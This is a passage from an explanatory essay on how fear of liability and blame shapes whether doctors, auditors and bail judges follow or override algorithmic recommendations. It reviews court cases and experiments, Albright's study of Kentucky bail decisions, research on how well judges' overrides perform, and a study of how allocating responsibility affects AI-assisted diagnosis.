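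Berz disagrees with Froomkin and colleagues less than their respective conclusions suggest. Froomkin and colleagues predict how American law will treat machines proven to outperform doctors, while Berz interprets English law at a time when many systems are hard to understand. If an AI were reliable, well explained and officially endorsed, it could meet Berz's conditions for a duty to rely on it. They mainly disagree about whether accuracy would be enough without the explanation.

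### Blame in either direction

In a 2025 article in JAMA Health Forum, Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and a colleague describe a "no-win" situation in which doctors are fully accountable for decisions made with tools they may not understand, according to Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025). A doctor can err by relying on the AI when it is wrong or by not relying on it when it is right, and observers consistently hold the doctor more liable than the vendor, the hospital or the regulator.

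In Bernstein's study, half of the participants sided against the radiologist even when the AI had missed the same bleed, so agreeing with the AI does not fully protect a doctor. But doctors can still lose more often when they override the AI, and that difference gives them an incentive to follow it.

Patil and colleagues want hospitals to take over some of the burden. They suggest checklists for evaluating the AI's advice, simulation training, and records of how patients fare, so that doctors can learn when the system is reliable (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *Rx*, 2025). Myers quotes a typical complaint from doctors about AI: "Sometimes it's right and sometimes it's wrong, and I don't know when or why." These doctors cannot estimate q in the formula, and outcome records would help them do so.

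In the 1995 experiment on auditors, judges were harsher on those who used their firm's aid incompletely but gave no credit to those who completed it. Doctors who use a hospital's checklist could be treated the same way in court.

### Lawsuits over medical software

Court decisions could show whether real judges and juries behave like the participants in experiments, but there are very few relevant ones. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and examined 51 decisions on physical injuries involving AI or other software. Some of the 51 were not about health care, and many of the medical ones concerned faults that no doctor had a chance to override. In one, a confusing drug-management program made physicians think they had scheduled medication when they had not.

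The most relevant case is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (Alabama, 2023). Physicians followed a heart-screening program that wrongly classified a young adult as normal, despite a family history of congenital heart defects. The patient died weeks later. The court allowed the claim against the physicians to go to trial on the argument that they should have questioned the program's result or reached the right decision on their own. Following the software did not protect them from a lawsuit, although the ruling was not a finding of negligence.

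The same court dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because its licensing agreement left final decisions to the physicians. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate these terms, for example by requiring developers to pay for errors in the software's output while the hospital pays for misuse. They think hospitals are in a good position to insist because many developers are competing for their business.

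Patients who sue a doctor for following an AI must show that doing so was unreasonable. Mello and Guha think this is difficult when a system works better for some groups than for others, because the doctor may have had no way to know it was unreliable for that patient. Doctors who follow bad advice may therefore be better protected than a mock verdict suggests. Courts also seem to treat AI like any other software, so a ruling about a simple program could apply to a far more capable one.

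Fifty-one decisions are not enough to estimate the middle term of the formula, and the few claims that lead to a written decision are not typical of the rest. More recent sources describe a similar shortage of cases. *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, finds little case law on the duty of care, causation or the division of liability when patients seek compensation for injuries involving AI.

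Canadian figures suggest that few doctors had run into serious trouble over AI by early 2025. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* analyzed calls to the Canadian Medical Protective Association, which gives legal support to about 95% of the country's practicing physicians. In two years, the association's advisers recorded 46 cases of doctors seeking guidance or raising concerns about AI. The number of lawsuits was presumably smaller.

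Courts may become less willing to make doctors pay damages. Martin Hilbert, who studies the social role of algorithms at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. This shift, like a liability shield, would help only doctors who followed a faulty system.

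## What auditors, bail judges and doctors do when they expect blame

A penalty for overriding a decision aid can influence professionals only if they expect it. Some probably do, since the medical students in Pezzo and Pezzo's experiment accurately predicted how undergraduates would rate a doctor. Professionals who misjudge how jurors or voters will react will still act on what they expect. The most direct evidence on how professionals behave is about auditors and bail judges, while most of the evidence on doctors is what they say they would do.

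### Auditors who expect a lawsuit

*The effects of control risk and litigation risk on decision aid reliance* (Gomaa, Hunton and Rose, 2008) reports an experiment with 118 auditors who had a decision aid. The researchers varied the litigation risk (the chance of a lawsuit over the audit) and the control risk (the chance that the client's own procedures would miss an error in the accounts). Auditors relied more on the aid's recommendation when either risk was high.

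According to *Auditors & Decision Aids*, a seminar abstract on the same study, the researchers made the recommendation unrealistic, so auditors thinking only about the accounts had good reason to depart from it. When both risks were high, however, auditors appeared to defer to it, and they became less confident in their decisions.

The drop in confidence suggests that the auditors relied on the aid for some reason other than thinking it was right. Those who relied on it most tended to believe that using it would help them defend their judgment in court. They may have thought of this justification only after following advice they doubted. But the researchers varied litigation risk themselves, and a higher chance of a lawsuit is little reason to think an unrealistic recommendation is correct.

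The auditors may have been wrong about how a court would judge them. Jurors in the 2002 study by Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton gave auditors credit only for following a reliable aid, and the judges in the 1995 experiment gave them none. An auditor who follows an unrealistic recommendation could therefore produce a worse audit without gaining a stronger legal defense.

The experiment shows that the threat of a lawsuit increases auditors' reliance on an aid. But the participants reported fairly low reliance in practice, mainly because they were unsure how accurate the aids were and had no refresher training.

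### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

The auditors in the experiment could not really be sued, whereas bail judges make decisions with real consequences. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used Kentucky court records from before and after a change in state law to study how judges respond to a recommendation.

Within a day of an arrest, a court employee phoned a judge and described the case. The judge set bail within a few minutes, and could require the defendant to post money or choose "lenient bail", which required none. The employee could also tell the judge whether the defendant's risk of being rearrested or missing court was low, moderate or high. The level came from a checklist that gave points for facts such as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear. Scores ran from 0 to 24, but judges heard only the level.

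In June 2011, a new law recommended lenient bail for defendants who scored 13 or less (low or moderate risk) and made no recommendation for those who scored 14 or more. The checklist stayed the same, and judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

The legislature wanted judges to be much more lenient than they had been. About 90% of cases qualified for the recommendation, but judges had previously granted lenient bail in only 32%. A recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered only scores below 4.

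Albright compares two theories of how such a recommendation might work. If it only helps judges predict what a defendant will do, it should have had no effect, because judges could already hear the risk level it was based on. If it makes mistakes less damaging to the judge, lenient bail should have become more common.

In Albright's model of the second theory, a judge compares two expected costs:

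- cost of requiring money = chance that the defendant stays in jail × cost to the judge of jailing someone
- cost of lenient bail = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

In an invented example, a judge loses 1 unit if a defendant is kept in jail and 4 units if a defendant given lenient bail commits misconduct. If requiring money has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, the judge will grant lenient bail when the chance of misconduct is below 12.5%. If a recommendation shifts a quarter of the blame for misconduct to the legislature, the judge loses only 3 units for it, and the threshold rises to about 16.7%, so the judge becomes more lenient without learning anything new about the defendants.

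### Estimating the effect of the recommendation

Albright analyzed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who received lenient bail, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the change among high-risk defendants. But judges still required money from roughly half of the defendants for whom the law recommended lenient bail, so any protection from blame was often not enough to persuade them.

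A second comparison looks at defendants near the cut-off. Those with scores of 13 and 14 are very similar, but only those with 13 received the recommendation. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. The recommendation doesn't explain the whole gap, because defendants above the cut-off were also labeled "high risk" and were more likely to have a felony conviction. Those differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points. The gap therefore grew by 6.2 points, which is about 40% of the 16% rate of lenient bail at a score of 14.

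The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had previously ignored it, part of the increase could come from the new information. To check this, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in lenient bail across that boundary was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after, which suggests that judges had already used risk levels in about 80% of cases.

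Adjusting for the other 20% gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, which is an increase of about 30–40% in lenient bail for defendants near the cut-off. This range accounts for uncertainty about the labels but not for chance variation, so the true uncertainty is greater, especially because the records cover less than three months before the law.

### Whether fear of blame explains the change

Albright inferred judges' fear of blame from the pattern of their decisions, rather than observing or measuring it. In *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Minneapolis Fed, Albright suggests that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

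Albright also gives anecdotes of officials who were criticized or defended themselves in this way. Judges in New York City often told the courtroom that the law had forced them to release someone. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. These cases show that a recommendation can matter in a public argument about blame, but they don't show that Kentucky judges had this in mind.

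Judges may have had other reasons to follow the recommendation. They knew that a moderate-risk defendant was riskier than a low-risk one, but not how likely either was to commit misconduct, so they could have taken the recommendation as a sign that moderate risk was lower than they had thought. Albright's first theory excludes this possibility because it assumes that the recommendation conveys only the risk level.

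Albright's results for the simplest cases make this explanation less convincing. Among people charged with misdemeanors who had a risk score of 0, the share given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%, even though judges could already see that these defendants were low risk. But judges might have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature rather than worry about blame.

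Albright cites a study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement in which release rates fell by half after the agency removed its recommendations to release people. The agency's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the recommendations. It also does not show the officers' motives.

In the auditor experiment, Gomaa and colleagues could vary the threat of a lawsuit and ask auditors what they were thinking, but their answers had no real consequences. Albright used Kentucky records of decisions that could send people to jail, but had to infer the judges' reasons. Both sets of results fit the idea that professionals follow advice partly to protect themselves, and together they make it more plausible than either would alone.

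Kentucky judges may have overestimated how much the recommendation protected them, since Ozer and colleagues found that following an algorithm's lenient advice did not reduce the public's blame for a judge. But a state law may be a better excuse than a computer program, because the public can hold the legislators who passed the law responsible.

### Judges before an election

A stronger test of motive would vary public scrutiny while keeping the algorithm the same, and elections come close to doing this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail decisions around competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards.

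The return to normal suggests that the judges were responding to the election. If they had learned to trust the algorithm, they should have kept following it. Fear of blame is a plausible reason, because if a judge releases a high-risk defendant just before an election and the defendant commits a crime, an opponent can use the release against the judge.

However, judges who wanted to look tough might have detained more high-risk defendants even without a recommendation. The election findings are therefore stronger evidence that public scrutiny changes decisions than that judges use the algorithm to avoid blame.

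Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny will not make judges use algorithms more effectively. Even when detaining more people protects the judge, it locks up some who would have returned to court without committing a crime.

### How good judges' overrides are

If judges usually override an algorithm for good reasons, pressure to follow it will make their decisions worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested the quality of judges' overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city.

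The study compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, because a lenient judge releases more people and so has more opportunities for something to go wrong. For example, a judge who releases 70% of defendants is compared with an algorithm that releases the 70% it rates least risky.

Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used the differences between judges to estimate how often the detained defendants would have committed misconduct.

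About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, without releasing any more people.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make good use of information it did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight than the less successful judges to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to demographic factors such as race. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, so a court could not identify the better judges by counting overrides. Penalizing all overrides would discourage the good ones as well as the bad.

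Fear of blame may also cause some bad overrides. After one defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the less successful judges became more likely to detain other defendants who appeared low-risk. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a memorable but uninformative event. Albright notes that the judges may also have expected closer public scrutiny. If so, fear of blame makes judges more likely both to follow recommendations to detain and to override recommendations to release.

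### Judges who ignored their risk tool

Judges sometimes ignore an algorithm. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania about a tool the state introduced in 2020 to help with sentencing. Only two said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. Others called it useless or a waste of time. One judge did not believe their county used such a tool and phoned a supervisor about it during the interview.

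These judges showed no clear sign of fearing blame for ignoring the tool, but the tool gave them little reason to fear it. It was meant to prompt judges to order a background report before sentencing. After years of public opposition, the state had removed the risk scores from the judges' screen. The tool showed "Additional Information" if a defendant's risk was low or high, and "NA" if it was in between.

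A newspaper could hardly accuse a judge of ignoring a warning when the label might also mean that the defendant was unusually safe. The label would also be of little help in excusing a lenient sentence. One judge pointed out, however, that people might read it as a sign of danger because they knew it came from a risk tool.

Pruss attributes the tool's failure mainly to how the state designed and introduced it. Many judges had fixed habits about ordering background reports, and in some counties the reports mostly contained information that judges could get by talking to the defendant. Judges had also received little useful information about the tool. These practical problems could easily have mattered more than any concern about blame.

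Some judges also considered independence part of the job. One told Pruss that they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot", a view similar to the public's in experiments by Ozer and colleagues. But most of the judges generally followed sentencing guidelines, and many wanted better data, so they did not oppose advice in general.

Pruss approached 86 judges to get 15 interviews, so the sample may not be typical. The bias is probably helpful, because judges who agree to discuss a risk tool are likely to know more about it than those who refuse. The state's analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

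### Doctors' worries about disagreeing with AI

Interviews with doctors have produced mixed findings. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025; XAI means "explainable AI") reports interviews with 10 physicians, mostly residents, about an imaginary AI that recommends drug doses and explains its advice. The interviewers asked about possible mistakes without mentioning the law. Most of the physicians said they would disregard the AI completely if it disagreed with them, which Mansi and Riedl attribute to fear of additional liability.

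Tacconelli and colleagues note the common belief that fear of malpractice suits discourages doctors from following AI. If so, doctors respond to legal risk in the opposite way from the auditors. Doctors who ignore AI to avoid a lawsuit could also be increasing their risk, because American mock jurors tended to judge doctors more harshly for rejecting it.

But the quotations in the paper do not clearly show that fear of liability was the reason. One physician would have relied on familiar methods because they had been reliable. Another thought there would be "no harm no foul" if a doctor rejected bad suggestions, and so does not seem to have expected any penalty for overriding.

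The physicians were clearer about what usually protects them. One said that following a hospital's guidelines protects a doctor from liability, and felt much more comfortable prescribing a drug after consulting a specialist or documenting the specialist's notes. They did not know whether an AI recommendation would also protect them. One worried about how a lawyer might use a record of whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* passes on advice that doctors should record their reasons either way, and should give reasons beyond the AI's recommendation itself.

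Some doctors expect to be blamed for overriding AI advice. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), clinicians tried an AI system designed for medical emergencies. Some worried that choosing a different plan from the AI's could make colleagues distrust them or lead to legal consequences, and one thought going against the system would be harder for junior doctors. Twelve participants still ignored the recommendations, several because they considered them too simple for a complicated emergency.

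In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, an interview study about patients with several long-term conditions, 3 of 20 professionals raised the legal implications of not following an AI. Two thought AI could help them document and justify their decisions. The physicians in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were also wary of the legal risk of departing from an AI's recommendation in psychiatric care, where the AI might flag a patient as a suicide risk and the doctor might disagree after talking to the patient.

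Doctors who avoid AI may still have this worry, because patients can consult a chatbot themselves and the doctor might then have to explain why they did not follow its advice. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of British general practitioners, one respondent feared that a patient would sue over "a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". Another expected chatbot advice to appear in lawsuits and encourage defensive medicine.

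The interviews show that some doctors think about legal risk when they disagree with AI, but they don't show how many change their decisions because of it. Doctors may also mention the law because it is a respectable reason for rejecting a tool they dislike.

### An experiment on shared responsibility

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested more directly whether responsibility affects doctors' decisions. In their experiment, 96 Chinese doctors diagnosed ten written cases. For each case, they gave an initial diagnosis, saw ChatGPT's advice, and could change their answer if the two disagreed.

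Three of the four groups read a statement about how the doctor and the AI's developers shared responsibility. The first statement made the doctor fully responsible, and the second divided responsibility equally. In the third, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic responsibility", the system reminded the doctor about accountability whenever they disagreed with the AI.

| Responsibility statement | Correct final diagnoses |
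|---|---:|
| None | 59.2% |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% |
| Reminder when doctor and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Doctors who were told they had an equal share of responsibility agreed with the AI more often and revised more of their diagnoses than doctors who were told they were fully responsible or were told nothing about responsibility. This fits Albright's theory that people follow advice more readily when someone else will take part of the blame. Telling doctors they were fully responsible made little difference compared with telling them nothing, perhaps because doctors already assume they will be held responsible.

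*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 136 American prescribers, gives some support to this. Respondents were asked about AI systems that prescribe drugs without a doctor reviewing each prescription. They held organizations more responsible than individuals when something went wrong, but accepted more responsibility themselves if the AI had referred the case to a clinician. They seem to expect blame mainly for decisions they have a chance to make.

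Following the AI more often did not necessarily improve the doctors' diagnoses. The group with equal responsibility was 9.6 points less accurate than the group with no statement, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Its members' confidence was also a much poorer guide to their accuracy. The group that received reminders also revised its diagnoses more often, but was 12.5 points more accurate than the group with no statement (p = 0.004).

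Sharing blame may have made doctors less careful about which advice they accepted, and the reminders may have made them check it. Liu and Wu acknowledge that they did not measure how responsible the doctors felt. A reminder shown when the doctor and the algorithm disagree could also help by making the doctor reread the case. An experiment could test this with a prompt that does not mention responsibility.

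The study had only 24 doctors in each group and involved no real patients or lawsuits, so its results are a weak guide to what would happen in a hospital. But they are relevant to the American Medical Association's proposal for a liability shield. If a shield led doctors to follow AI more often by reducing their share of the blame, patients would benefit only if the doctors still noticed when the AI was wrong.
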